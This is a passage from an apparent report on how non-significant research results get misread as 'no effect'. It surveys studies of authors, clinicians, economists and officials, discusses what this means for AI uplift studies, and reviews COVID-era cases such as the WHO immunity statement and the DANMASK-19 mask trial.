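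Psychologists seem to do no better. *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology* examined every non-significant finding mentioned in the abstracts of three journals in 2015, and judged that authors had wrongly inferred "no effect" in 72% of cases. Abstracts have little room for qualifications, though, and authors may be more careful elsewhere in the paper. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* gives this some support, as it found "no effect" wording in 84% of titles, 64% of abstracts and 41% of results sections. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) coded discussion sections instead, because authors have space there to explain themselves. Their sample was 599 articles from ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021, and they counted any interpretation that suggested the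 effect does not exist.

| Survey | Text examined | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alderson and Chalmers | 1,212 Cochrane abstracts, 2001–2002 | Unqualified "no difference" or "no effect" | 21.3% |
| Marson Smith and colleagues | 460 Cochrane abstracts, 2017 | The same two claims | 7.8% |
| Gates and Ealing | Conclusions on 120 comparisons, 2016–2017 | "No benefit" | 54% |
| Hemming and colleagues | 50 trial abstracts, 2017 onwards | Any conclusion of no difference | 56% |
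| *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology* | 137 findings in psychology abstracts, 2015 | Inference that the effect was absent | 72% |

These percentages measure how often authors claimed more than they had justified. Hemming and colleagues did not check whether each interval excluded effects that would matter to patients, and they acknowledge that some of the 28 conclusions of "no difference" could be right.

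### Whether authors used the interval

Gewandter, McDermott and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretation of confidence intervals in clinical trials with non-significant results*, collected 247 trials from six leading medical journals in 2014. Of these, 99 had no significant result on a primary outcome, and for 78 of the 99 they could compare the confidence interval with a benchmark effect. In 18 reports, the benchmark was the effect that the trial's researchers had said would matter to patients. In the other 60, it was the effect that the researchers had assumed when they calculated how many patients to enrol.

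In 50 of the 78 trials (64%), the interval excluded the benchmark, so the researchers could have said that the data counted against an effect of that size. In another 22, the interval included the benchmark, so the result was inconclusive. But in 61 reports, the researchers did not say what their interval meant. Researchers acknowledged that an important effect remained possible in only four of the 22 inconclusive trials, which leaves 18 of the 78, nearly a quarter, with an inconclusive result and no warning to the reader. That share is probably a better guide to how often a null result in a leading journal will mislead an official than the figures above 50%, although it counts silence as well as false claims.

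Researchers may set a margin in advance and then not use it. *Definition, analysis, reporting, and interpretation of perioperative bleeding in randomized controlled trials* reviewed 115 trials that measured bleeding around surgery. Twelve were non-inferiority or equivalence trials, which depend entirely on a margin, but none of their reports mentioned it in the discussion or conclusion.

Some researchers routinely admit uncertainty. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* examined 852 new and updated Cochrane reviews from 2010 and early 2011. In 58% of them, the authors concluded that the evidence on at least one treatment was insufficient to support or refute its use. Reviewers summarising other people's trials may find this easier to say than researchers who have spent years on their own. Hemming and colleagues suspect that authors, editors and patients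 all want a definite answer. They also think that some journal editors insist on "not significant" to stop authors talking up a result that narrowly missed the threshold.

### Backing the treatment anyway

In *Listen to the data when results are not significant* (2008), Hewitt, Mitchell and Torgerson found that some authors still supported a treatment after a null result, even when there was evidence that it might be harmful. They call this "interpretive bias", which can work in either direction. They explain that an author may blame a null result on low power rather than a lack of effect, by calling it "borderline" or saying that the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

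The same sentence about a modest sample may be true, but its importance depends on whether the confidence interval includes a worthwhile benefit and how much harm it also includes. If a trial's interval runs from a small benefit to a large harm, a lack of power is no reason to recommend the treatment.

*Are potentially clinically meaningful benefits misinterpreted in cardiovascular randomized trials?* compared authors' conclusions with their data in heart trials that had null results. In 18 of the trials, the authors concluded that the treatment was superior. In 12 of those, the best estimate was a risk reduction of at least 6% and the favourable end of the interval was a reduction of at least 25%, levels that the survey treated as potentially meaningful. In two trials, neither figure reached its threshold. Most of the claims of superiority therefore overstated a possible benefit that the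 data did suggest.

Authors have more freedom in how they report results when they haven't committed to a primary outcome. *“Spin” in wound care research* examined 43 such trials for spin, which means presenting results more favourably than the data warrant. Researchers claimed a benefit in 37 of the abstracts, but 15 of those 37 contained either no statistical analysis or only non-significant findings.

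### Are null results usually uninformative?

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron have the best evidence against the assumption, shared by all of these surveys, that "no effect" is usually too strong a conclusion. They collected 169 null results for primary outcomes from trials that six leading medical journals published in 2021. For each result, they calculated a likelihood ratio, which is how many times better the data fitted "no effect" than the effect the researchers had planned for. The ratio favoured "no effect" in 154 cases. It was above 10 in 69% of cases, above 100 in 52% and above 1,000 in 30%. They conclude that research on a treatment should probably stop when the ratio is above 100.

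Their result fits with the earlier survey by Gewandter and colleagues. The 95% interval excluded the planned effect in 77% of the 2021 results, compared with 64% of the 2014 trials when measured against a similar benchmark. Both surveys suggest that most null results in leading medical journals are informative about the effect the researchers were looking for. P values hardly helped to identify the informative ones. The ratio was above 100 for 45% of results with a P value between 0.05 and 0.25, and for 50% of those with a P value above 0.75. An official therefore has almost no basis for treating P = 0.9 as firmer proof of "no effect" than P = 0.1.

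However, the 52% depends heavily on the planned effects. One trial compared two disinfectants for preventing infections after surgery, and the researchers had planned for one of them to cut infections by a third. The observed risk ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.14, and the data were about 15,000 times more likely under no effect than under the planned effect. Putting smaller effects into the same formula gives very different answers.

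| Reduction in infections compared with "no effect" | Likelihood ratio in favour of "no effect" |
|---|---|
| 33% (the planned effect) | 15,000 |
| 25% | 100 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 0.97 |

The trial provides decisive evidence against a reduction of a third, but almost no help in deciding between no reduction and a reduction of a tenth. A reduction of a tenth could well be worthwhile for a cheap disinfectant that hospitals use on millions of patients. Stopping research at a ratio of 100 makes sense only if nobody would care about an effect smaller than the planned one.

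Planned effects are often too large to serve as that kind of benchmark. Hemming and colleagues note that they are seldom based on the smallest effect that would matter, and tend to be much larger than the effects trials find. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron used the planned effects as given, but point out that readers can put any alternative into the formula. The same weakness affects 60 of the 78 comparisons in Gewandter and colleagues' study, so their 64% may be too generous as well.

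*Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology* reanalysed its 137 findings with Bayes factors, and fewer than 5% favoured "no effect" by more than 10 to 1, compared with 69% of the medical results. This is probably partly because the alternatives in a Bayes factor include small effects, which are hard to tell from zero, and partly because psychology experiments tend to be much smaller than trials in leading medical journals, where the median in the sample of Hemming and colleagues was 694 participants. The medical figure is therefore not a reliable guide to fields where studies have a few dozen participants.

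*Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* argues that even "no evidence of a difference" is wrong for most null results. If researchers repeated a study many times and kept getting the same non-zero estimate, the pooled interval would eventually exclude zero, so each study must have contributed some evidence of a difference. This is correct, but the amount can be tiny. The data from the invented trial with 10 and 14 successes favour a ratio of 1.4 over no effect by only about 1.5 to 1, even though 1.4 is the ratio that fits them best.

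Perneger and Gayet-Ageron accept that absence of evidence is logically not evidence of absence, but they show that a non-significant result is often not an absence of evidence. It is a misuse of the maxim to dismiss a trial of several thousand people whose interval excludes any large effect. Hemming and colleagues can make the opposite mistake. They cite a trial of blood plasma from recovered patients that found a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.07. A later Bayesian analysis gave a 64% chance of "any benefit", which they take to show how the result differs from conclusive evidence of no benefit. But "any benefit" includes benefits too small to notice, and the interval already counts against a change of more than about 7% in either direction.

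### From the page to the reader

These surveys covered only published wording. They could show that a paper contained the phrase "did not reduce deaths" and left out the interval, but not whether the author believed the phrase, since an editor may have chosen it. They also could not show how a doctor or an official understood it. Hemming and colleagues put "not beneficial", "similar" and "no difference" in one category because they expect readers to understand them in much the same way. Marson Smith and colleagues warn that such wording may lead to dangerously misinformed decisions, partly because many people read only the abstract. Both expectations are plausible, but testing them requires experiments in which people read different versions of the same result.

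## How readers and officials understand null results

Several groups of researchers have run experiments on how readers understand null results. Most of their experiments assigned readers at random to different versions of the same result, so that any systematic difference in the answers came from the version. The readers were mainly scientists, doctors and students, though a few experiments recruited policymakers.

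### Trained readers and the 0.05 threshold

McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, showed researchers an invented study of how long patients lived after a diagnosis. Patients lived 8.2 months on average in Group A and 7.5 in Group B. The researchers had to choose the statement that described the result, "speaking only of the subjects who took part". This doesn't require any statistics, since 8.2 is greater than 7.5, but researchers were much less willing to say that Group A had lived longer when the P value printed with the averages was above 0.05. The participants included authors from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *American Economic Review*, and members of a leading psychology journal's editorial board.

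One objection is that this was a trick question, since researchers know that 8.2 is greater than 7.5 and may have assumed that the real question was whether the difference was significant. McShane and Gal reply that it is just as easy to see that a P value of 0.27 isn't significant, so ease can't explain why researchers answered that question instead. They also say that this reaction is what they wanted to show, because the mere presence of a P value led people to treat a question about the data as one about significance.

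In a second study, McShane and Gal asked researchers what was likely to happen to future patients, and the answers again depended on whether P was below 0.05. The threshold also affected researchers' hypothetical choices based on the data, though less strongly. It is a particularly poor guide to such choices. If P is 0.27 and both treatments seemed equally promising beforehand, there is a more than 85% chance (with a flat prior) that the treatment with the better average really is better. A patient who had to choose between them, with nothing else to separate them, should choose that treatment.

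McShane and Gal (2017), in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, found that statisticians also treated evidence differently on either side of 0.05. This is called dichotomous reading, in which the reader treats an effect as present if P is below the threshold and absent if it is above. One question asked which of two drugs the reader would take to maximise the chance of recovery. The question mentioned only recovery, but "indifferent" could be a sensible answer if it also covered side effects and price, which a patient would want to know about in real life.

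A reasonable defence of thresholds is that someone who fixes a cut-off in advance and always acts on it will limit how often they raise a false alarm over the long run. This can justify acting as if a drug doesn't work, but not saying that two groups of patients lived equally long when they didn't.

*A weapon of math destruction* (2017), a post on a linguistics blog, reports that undergraduates without statistical training were less likely to make these errors. Ministers without that training can still be misled, because they mostly read summaries by people who have it. If an adviser summarises 8.2 and 7.5 months as "no difference", the minister never sees the two numbers.

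### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval should make it harder to read a result as a simple yes or no, because it shows a range of values. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, tested whether people know what the range means. They told 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers that a professor had run an experiment and reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for the mean. Participants marked six statements as true or false. All six were false by the textbook definition, and the instructions said that this was possible.

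| Statement | First-years who agreed | Master's students who agreed | Researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability that the true mean is above 0 is at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| There is less than a 5% probability that the true mean is 0 | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the true mean is 0 is probably wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| With 95% probability, the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58% | 50% | 59% |
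| We can have 95% confidence that it is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| In repeated experiments, the true mean falls between 0.1 and 0.4 95% of the time | 66% | 79% | 58% |

On average, first-years agreed with 3.51 of the six statements and researchers with 3.45, although the first-years had not yet taken a class on drawing conclusions from samples. Only three researchers rejected all six. Those who rated their own statistical experience more highly did no better.

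These poor results are close to what guessing would produce. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would agree with three on average and would reject all six about 1.6% of the time. On the questionnaire, 2% of first-years and 3% of researchers rejected all six. Because every statement was false and there was no "don't know" option, the questionnaire couldn't distinguish people with a firm misconception from people with no idea.

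When researchers in Madrid repeated the exercise with 313 first-years and 158 master's students, they added two correct statements. The first-years agreed with correct and incorrect statements at about the same rate, as people who were guessing would. The master's students agreed more often with the correct ones, so their training had taught them something. But when the researchers asked afterwards which answers had been guesses, only 15 of 144 master's students stood by all their answers, and 18 would rather have skipped every question. The Madrid study did not include working researchers, so it can't show how many of the original 120 were guessing.

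Critics also dispute whether the statements are false. Miller and Ulrich (2015) suggested that people may have understood some of them in a sense that is true. "95% probability" could describe how often claims produced by this method are correct, which is close to the definition. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues rejected this defence in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015). The dispute matters much less to officials than to statisticians. An official who thinks there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.65 and 3.0 has the definition wrong and is ignoring whatever was known beforehand, but will at least remember that a ratio of 3 is possible.

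For null results, the more damaging mistake is to conclude that there is no effect because the interval includes "no effect". The questionnaire could not detect this mistake because its interval, 0.1 to 0.4, excluded zero. In an experiment by Fidler and Loftus (2009), cited by Hoekstra and colleagues, about 30% of students interpreted an interval that included "no effect" as showing no effect. The error was more common when the students saw the same data as a significance test. A later experiment with researchers found a similar advantage for intervals, so they seem to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

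Some readers also misunderstand the values inside the interval. Hoekstra and colleagues report a study in which a third of graduate students thought every value in it was equally well supported. In the small invented trial, where 10 people succeeded without the tool and 14 with it, the data fit a ratio of 1.4 about seven times as well as they fit either end of the interval, 0.65 or 3.0. An official who doesn't know this could think a tripling is as likely as a modest improvement. In another study, more than half of the students misread the interval in some other way, for example as the range of participants' scores. An official who read it that way would think it described differences between people rather than uncertainty about the average effect.

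### The null result penalty

*The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey in which economists judged the quality of studies, whereas readers in the earlier experiments judged what a result meant. The researchers invited 14,087 economists from 200 leading institutions, and 480 completed the survey. About a quarter were doctoral students, 13% were associate editors of journals and 7% were editors. Each economist read four short descriptions of studies, loosely based on real ones.

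One description concerned a programme that gave $8,000 to students from low-income families. The study had 1,188 participants, and 17% of those who did not receive the money completed a degree. The programme raised completion by a significant 6.6 percentage points in one version of the description and by a non-significant 1.1 points in the other. The standard error was 2.9 points in both, so the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly 1 to 12 points in the significant version and from −5 to 7 in the null version. The null result was inconclusive because its interval included the 6.6-point effect reported in the other version.

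The economists thought a study with a null result had a 14.1 percentage point lower chance of publication in a named journal (95% interval 11.9 to 16.2), or about a quarter lower. They also rated its quality 0.37 standard deviations lower and its importance 0.33 standard deviations lower. Editors and highly cited researchers applied about the same penalty as doctoral students.

Part of this penalty may be reasonable. Chopra and colleagues changed the size of the effect along with its significance, and a programme that helps more students is arguably a more important discovery. But the economists also rated the study's quality lower, and a smaller effect doesn't make an experiment worse. McShane and Gal's description task avoids mixing effect size with significance because it changed the P value and kept the averages the same.

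In a follow-up experiment, Chopra and colleagues asked 95 graduate students and early-career researchers to rate how precisely each study had estimated its main result. The standard errors were again identical, but participants rated the null results as 1.27 standard deviations less precise. Chopra and colleagues suspect that people use a simple rule of thumb. Readers may be comparing the estimate with its standard error, so that an effect of 1.1 points with a standard error of 2.9 looks like noise, while an effect of 6.6 points with the same standard error looks solid. That comparison measures how far the result is from zero, whereas the standard error alone indicates its precision.

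Readers who assume that null results are imprecise make the opposite error from those who read them as "no effect". They will dismiss the large invented trial, with 104 successes, as readily as the small one, although the large trial rules out a doubling.

Chopra and colleagues added invented expert forecasts to some of the study descriptions. The penalty for a null result hardly changed when the experts had predicted an effect near zero, but it grew by 6.3 percentage points (interval 1.1 to 11.4) when they had predicted a large one. The economists who read the descriptions apparently expected journals to be hardest on null results that contradicted expert forecasts, even though those results could change the most minds.

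Chopra and colleagues also varied how they reported uncertainty, showing some economists a P value and others the standard error. The penalty for null results on publication chances was 3.7 percentage points, or about 30%, larger with P values. The interval ran from 0.6 points smaller to 7.9 points larger, and P was 0.092. By the usual convention, this is itself a null result. It is also inconclusive, because 7.9 points would be more than half the average penalty. In a short summary with the same title, Chopra (2023) leaves out the interval and says the 3.7 points demonstrate that the way researchers communicate uncertainty matters. The quality ratings are better evidence for that claim, since economists who saw P values marked null results down by a further 34% of a standard deviation, with an interval from 10% to 58%. Replacing P values with standard errors therefore probably helps, but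 it is unclear how much it improves publication chances.

Only 3.4% of the invited economists finished the survey, and those who did may care more than others about research methods. They were also predicting how journals would treat hypothetical papers. The study's main result was statistically significant, and the *Economic Journal* published the final version in 2024.

### Spin

Authors can also influence how readers understand a null result by choosing what to emphasise. In 2014, Boutron and colleagues published a randomised trial of such spin, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They collected abstracts of cancer trials whose conclusions favoured the treatment despite a null result for the primary outcome, and rewrote each abstract without the spin. Of 300 clinicians, half read an original and half read a rewritten abstract, and none knew what the study was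 testing.

Some authors spun their results by reporting only the secondary outcomes that were significant, while others focused on a subgroup of patients or didn't say which outcome was primary. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average ratings on scales from 0 to 10.

| What clinicians rated | With spin | Without spin | Difference | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
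| Whether the treatment would benefit patients | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | 0.030 |
| Rigour of the trial's methods | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | 0.034 |
| Interest in reading the full article | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 | 0.029 |
| Importance of the study | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Interest in another trial of the treatment | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 0.061 |

Clinicians who read the spun abstracts thought the trials were less rigorous, so they had noticed that something was wrong, but they still thought the treatments were more likely to help than clinicians who read the abstracts without spin did. The interval for that effect runs from 0.07 to 1.35 points, so spin could have made almost no difference or raised the average rating by more than a tenth of the scale. Both groups gave ratings well below the midpoint, so even the spun abstracts didn't persuade most clinicians that the treatments worked.

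The last row of the table shows how a significance threshold can make similar results look different. Boutron and colleagues reported that spin made clinicians more interested in reading the article (by 0.77 points) but found "no statistically significant difference" in whether they wanted another trial (0.64 points, P = 0.061). The interval for the smaller effect runs from about zero to 1.3, so the data are compatible with an effect similar in size to the others. Someone who reads only the words could conclude that spin affects interest in the article but not interest in more research.

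Patients may be easier to sway than clinicians. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin"*, Boutron describes later experiments in which patients and caregivers read health news stories about drug studies with or without spin. For stories about large clinical trials, they rated the treatment's benefit at 7.2 on average with spin and 4.9 without. This difference of 2.3 points (interval 1.4 to 3.2) is about three times the difference among clinicians. The two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable, though. The later ones tested spin in drug news generally, so they don't show how patients react to null results.

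There is much less evidence on actual decisions. A systematic review, *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, found that only two of 35 reports covered how spin affects interpretation, and only one of those covered decisions. That report compared published articles on antidepressants for anxiety with reviews of the same trials by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell drugs in the United States. Three of the 16 trials without a positive result had spin in the published article, but the FDA had judged all three questionable or negative. This is encouraging about regulators who examine the trials themselves, but it is much weaker evidence about how a minister would interpret a published abstract or a press release.

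### Officials and precision

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The participants were policymakers, researchers and "policy practitioners", such as the staff of international organisations. They estimated a development programme's effect, saw results from evaluations of such programmes, and could then revise their estimate. Policymakers initially expected the largest effects and were the most certain, although they said they knew less about the programmes than the other groups did.

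Vivalt and Coville found that people changed their minds more after good news than after bad news, and were "relatively insensitive to confidence intervals". Vivalt's *Variance neglect* is named after the second bias, which is giving too little weight to how uncertain an estimate is.

In the invented trials, the sceptic's best guess starts at a ratio of 1. Without this bias, the sceptic would raise it to 1.16 after the small trial but to 1.35 after the trial with the same result and 1,000 people per group, because the larger trial's result deserves about ten times as much weight. An official with complete variance neglect would make the same guess after either trial.

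Strong prior beliefs alone can't explain variance neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to a study's precision. A policymaker who is very sure that a programme works should respond less to any study, but should still respond more to a precise study than to an imprecise one. Variance neglect leads officials to take too much from small studies and too little from large ones. With null results, they would find "no significant difference" about as reassuring in a trial of 100 people as in a trial of 10,000.

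Brazilian mayors seem to consider sample size when they judge research. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in 2,150 municipalities, run with the national association of municipalities. One measured how much mayors would pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and how much those results changed their beliefs. Mayors were willing to pay, and they valued studies with larger samples more. A research brief from Columbia Business School's Chazen Institute adds that officials were more likely to update their beliefs when the study was large.

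These findings may be compatible because they concern different pieces of information. A sample size is a single number, and most people already believe that a bigger study is better. To use an interval, a reader has to know what the two ends mean, compare its width with that of other intervals and decide how much to change their mind. An official could easily use a sample size without being able to use an interval. "Relatively insensitive" also allows for some attention to precision, and the two experiments involved different people and tasks. The most cautious interpretation is that officials care how reliable evidence is but often don't learn this from an interval.

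Sample size is sometimes misleading, so it can't simply replace the interval. When very few people succeed, even a huge study gives little information about the ratio, and a mayor who went by sample size would trust the study too much. The mayors also didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, although that difference could affect whether a policy would work in Brazil.

In their other experiment, Hjort and colleagues told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Adoption is an actual policy decision, unlike a rating or a hypothetical choice. However, the research had found that a cheap and simple policy works. The result doesn't show what mayors would have done after reading that a policy had no significant effect, or whether they would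 have distinguished an inconclusive study from one that ruled out a useful effect.

### How far this carries over to uplift studies

None of these experiments tested how officials read an uplift study, so any conclusion about how ministers or company boards understand one rests on analogy. Some of the analogies are fairly close. Biosecurity officials and company scientists often have the same statistical training as McShane and Gal's participants, and nothing about AI would prevent them from reading a P value of 0.06 as "no uplift". The economists' mistake about precision also seems likely to carry over, since the penalty was similar across the five descriptions, which covered very different subjects.

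The bias towards good news is harder to apply to uplift studies. In Vivalt and Coville's experiments, the good news was that a programme helped people, so a null result was disappointing. In an uplift study, a null result is good news for a company that wants to release its model, and perhaps for a minister who would prefer not to regulate. If people generally believe welcome results more readily, the same bias that would make them too slow to accept a null result about a school programme would make them too quick to accept one about a dangerous capability. A security official whose job is to look for threats might instead be too slow to accept it. These are guesses, and we can't tell from the existing experiments which is right.

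Spin could reverse in the same way. The cancer researchers emphasised whatever favoured their treatment, but a developer reporting on its own model would have a motive to emphasise whatever suggests that the model gives little help. Boutron's trials make it plausible that such a summary would affect readers, though the size of the effect on clinicians is a poor guide to its size for officials. The FDA comparison suggests that officials' access to the full data matters.

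Researchers could test this directly by randomly giving officials a report of either the small invented trial or the large one with 104 successes. Both reports would say "no significant difference" and include the interval, and officials would say whether the data are consistent with a doubling. The right answer is yes for the small trial and no for the large one. If the two groups gave similar answers, officials would be overlooking the difference that matters for the decision.

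The main obstacle would be finding enough officials. Suppose 70% of those shown the small trial said that a doubling was still possible, compared with 50% of those shown the large one. The researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 20 in each group, the chance would be about 25%, and they would probably get an inconclusive null result.

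## Public-health statements that turned uncertainty into "no effect"

Readers in an experiment see the researchers' wording directly, but in public life a result usually passes from a paper to its abstract, then to a press release, a headline and perhaps a minister's speech, and anyone along the way can change its meaning. Three cases from the COVID-19 pandemic are documented well enough to show where that happened. They can't show how often it happens, because they are well known for going wrong, and summaries that everyone understood get little coverage. They also can't show how much harm the misreadings did. Nobody counted the people who stopped wearing a mask because of a headline, and governments had many other reasons for what they did.

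In each case, the problem may have been that the study was too small, that it compared something other than what the public was asking about, that the authors worded the result badly, or that reporters changed it.

### "No evidence" of immunity

In April 2020, some governments were considering "immunity passports", certificates that would let people with antibodies to the virus travel or go back to work. The World Health Organization (WHO) advised against them in a scientific brief dated 24 April, *"Immunity passports" in the context of COVID-19* (2020). WHO wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered and had antibodies were protected from a second infection.

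The brief gave good reasons for caution. Most studies had found antibodies in recovered people, though sometimes at very low levels, but no study had examined whether those antibodies prevented reinfection. People with a certificate might also ignore public-health advice. The antibody tests needed further checks too, and inaccurate tests would have been a serious problem even if immunity were perfect. If 2% of people have had a disease, and a test detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 1 in 200 of the rest, nearly a quarter of the positive results are false.

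WHO then tweeted its "no evidence" sentence without the argument about passports. The Washington Times (2020) collected some of the headlines that followed. NPR's was "'No Evidence' Yet That Recovered COVID-19 Patients Are Immune, WHO Says", and Bloomberg's was "WHO Warns That You May Catch Coronavirus More Than Once". The UN's news service announced "no evidence" that recovered patients "cannot be reinfected", in a headline recorded by KFF's *U.N. News*, a digest of health-policy coverage. This differs from WHO's claim, because a past infection can give strong protection without making reinfection impossible.

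The statistician Nate Silver objected that by "no evidence" WHO meant something like "no definitive proof, yet", while the average person would take it to mean no immunity. On 25 April, WHO deleted the tweet and said that the thread had caused some concern. UN News (2020) reported that WHO now expected most infected people to develop an antibody response that would give "some level of protection", although it did not yet know how much or for how long.

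The original wording remained in some places after the correction. Two days later, the medical news site Healio (2020) still had "no evidence to date" in its headline, and a copy of the brief printed on 12 June still contained the sentence. In May 2021, WHO replaced the brief with *COVID-19 natural immunity* (2021), which cites four large studies estimating that infection gave 80–90% protection against reinfection for up to seven months.

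Low power was not the problem here, because there was no study of reinfection. Some headlines changed WHO's claim, but NPR's was close to the original and still gave readers the wrong idea, so most of the fault lay in WHO's wording. The sentence was true only if "evidence" meant a direct study of reinfection. WHO already had indirect evidence, since most recovered patients had antibodies, and its 2021 brief cites research going back to 2007 on how long antibodies last after SARS, a disease caused by a related virus. WHO's clarification must have relied on this kind of evidence, because it came a day after the original brief and said that no study had yet answered the question.

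It is harder to establish how officials interpreted the statement. The National reported that Britain and the United States had considered immunity passports, but only Chile had launched them. WHO's warning may have discouraged other governments, or they may have had their own doubts about the tests.

### The Danish mask trial

That same spring, researchers in Denmark ran a randomised trial called DANMASK-19, reported in *Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures* (Bundgaard, Bundgaard and colleagues, 2020). They recruited 6,024 adults who spent at least three hours a day outside the home among other people and did not wear a mask at work. They advised about half to wear a mask when out among others and gave them 50 surgical masks each. The rest were not given this advice. A month later, the researchers checked who had caught the virus, mainly through antibody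 tests that participants did at home.

The researchers expected about 2% of the participants without the recommendation to become infected, and they designed the trial to have 80% power to detect a drop to 1%. That required 4,636 people, and 4,862 completed the trial. In the mask group, 42 of 2,392 people (1.8%) became infected, compared with 53 of 2,470 (2.1%) in the other group. The odds ratio was 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.23. Because infections were rare, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are almost the same, so the data were compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase.

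The trial narrowly ruled out the halving it was designed to detect, but was inconclusive about smaller reductions. A reduction of a fifth, from 2% to 1.6%, could be well worthwhile in an epidemic, but a trial this size has a little under a one-in-five chance of detecting it. To have an 80% chance, the researchers would have needed about 17,000 people in each group.

Bundgaard and colleagues concluded that the recommendation did not reduce infections among wearers "by more than 50%" and that the data were compatible with smaller degrees of protection. They also named the inconclusive result as the trial's most important limitation. But a summary that omits the words "by more than 50%" turns their conclusion into a claim of no effect.

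The trial also tested something slightly different from what the public wanted to know, which was whether everyone should wear a mask. It tested advice to wear one, and only 46% of the mask group reported wearing a mask fully as recommended, while another 47% mostly did. It also measured only whether masks protected the people wearing them. Fewer than 5% of Danes wore masks outside hospitals at the time, so participants spent the month mostly among people without masks. Whether everyone should wear a mask depends partly on whether masks stop infected people from passing the virus on, and Bundgaard and colleagues said explicitly that their trial could not answer this.

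Many readers overlooked the difference between advising people to wear masks and people wearing them. In *Effectiveness of adding mask recommendations to other COVID-19 public health measures*, a summary for a trade publication, Mathias (2021) wrote that "wearing surgical masks" had not significantly reduced infections. Four years after the trial, *Reevaluating Mask Effectiveness* (2024) still called the two groups "masked" and "non-masked".

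People on both sides of the argument about mandates also claimed more than the results supported. *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19* (Matthews, 2021), a letter critical of mandates, calls the trial "well-powered", while *COVID-19 false dichotomies and a comprehensive review of the evidence* calls it "underpowered". The trial had good power to detect a halving and poor power to detect a reduction of a fifth, so each label is correct for a different effect size. The second article also states that medical masks in the trial "led to a ~20% personal protection", which treats the best estimate as an established effect even though the confidence interval includes the possibility of no protection.

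Reviewers at Johns Hopkins blamed the null result on low adherence as well as poor power. Adherence may have mattered, but the trial's data give this explanation little support. Among people who said they had worn masks exactly as instructed, 2.0% became infected, almost the same as in the group without the recommendation. That comparison is also weak evidence, because careful mask wearers may differ from other people in many ways and its interval is wide (0.56 to 1.54). False positives may also have pulled the result towards no difference. In an earlier check, the antibody test wrongly flagged about 1 in 200 uninfected people. That rate would mean about a dozen false positives in each group, though the researchers probably removed some of them when they excluded anyone who tested positive at the start.

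The journal's editors tried to prevent a misreading when they published the trial. According to Medical Xpress (2020), they correctly said that it did not conflict with US guidance in favour of masks. But they also said it showed that masks probably protect the wearer less than they protect other people. The trial had no data on protecting other people, so it could not show which effect was larger.

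These cautions came out at the same time as the trial, but the misreadings continued. A short summary can still be accurate. For example, the one-sentence summary from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) kept both the word "recommendation" and the 50% figure.

### "Masks don't work"

DANMASK-19 was one of 78 trials of masks, hand-washing and other physical measures in a January 2023 Cochrane review, *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues). Six community trials, with 13,919 participants, compared masks with no masks and used laboratory tests to confirm influenza or COVID-19. Together they gave a risk ratio of 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.42. Jefferson and colleagues wrote that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to this outcome.

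The interval does not justify that sentence. In a population where 40 in every 1,000 people would otherwise be infected, it allows for anything from 29 to 57 infections with masks. Few health ministers would call 11 fewer infections per 1,000 people little or no difference. The wording seems to have come from a best estimate close to 1 and a "moderate" rating for the certainty of the evidence. The review defines "moderate" as meaning that the true effect is probably close to the estimate but may be substantially different. Jefferson and colleagues had lowered the rating because the interval was so wide, but the sentence reflects this only in the word "probably".

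The same abstract contains several other null results, with noticeably different descriptions. (N95 respirators are close-fitting masks that filter the air.)

| Comparison and outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks or no masks, confirmed infection | 1.01 | 0.72 to 1.42 | "probably makes little or no difference" |
| Masks or no masks, flu-like illness | 0.95 | 0.84 to 1.09 | "probably makes little or no difference" |
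| N95 respirators or surgical masks, flu-like illness | 0.82 | 0.66 to 1.03 | "may be effective" |
| N95 respirators or surgical masks, respiratory illness diagnosed from symptoms | 0.70 | 0.45 to 1.10 | "very uncertain" |
| Hand hygiene or none, confirmed influenza | 0.91 | 0.63 to 1.30 | "little or no difference" |

An official who read only the last column would think the review had estimated the effect of masks as precisely for confirmed infection as for flu-like illness, although the interval for flu-like illness is less than half as wide. The hand-hygiene result has the same label even though its interval includes a 37% reduction. Jefferson and colleagues also wrote in their conclusions that there was "uncertainty about the effects of face masks", so anyone quoting the abstract could choose between two quite different messages.

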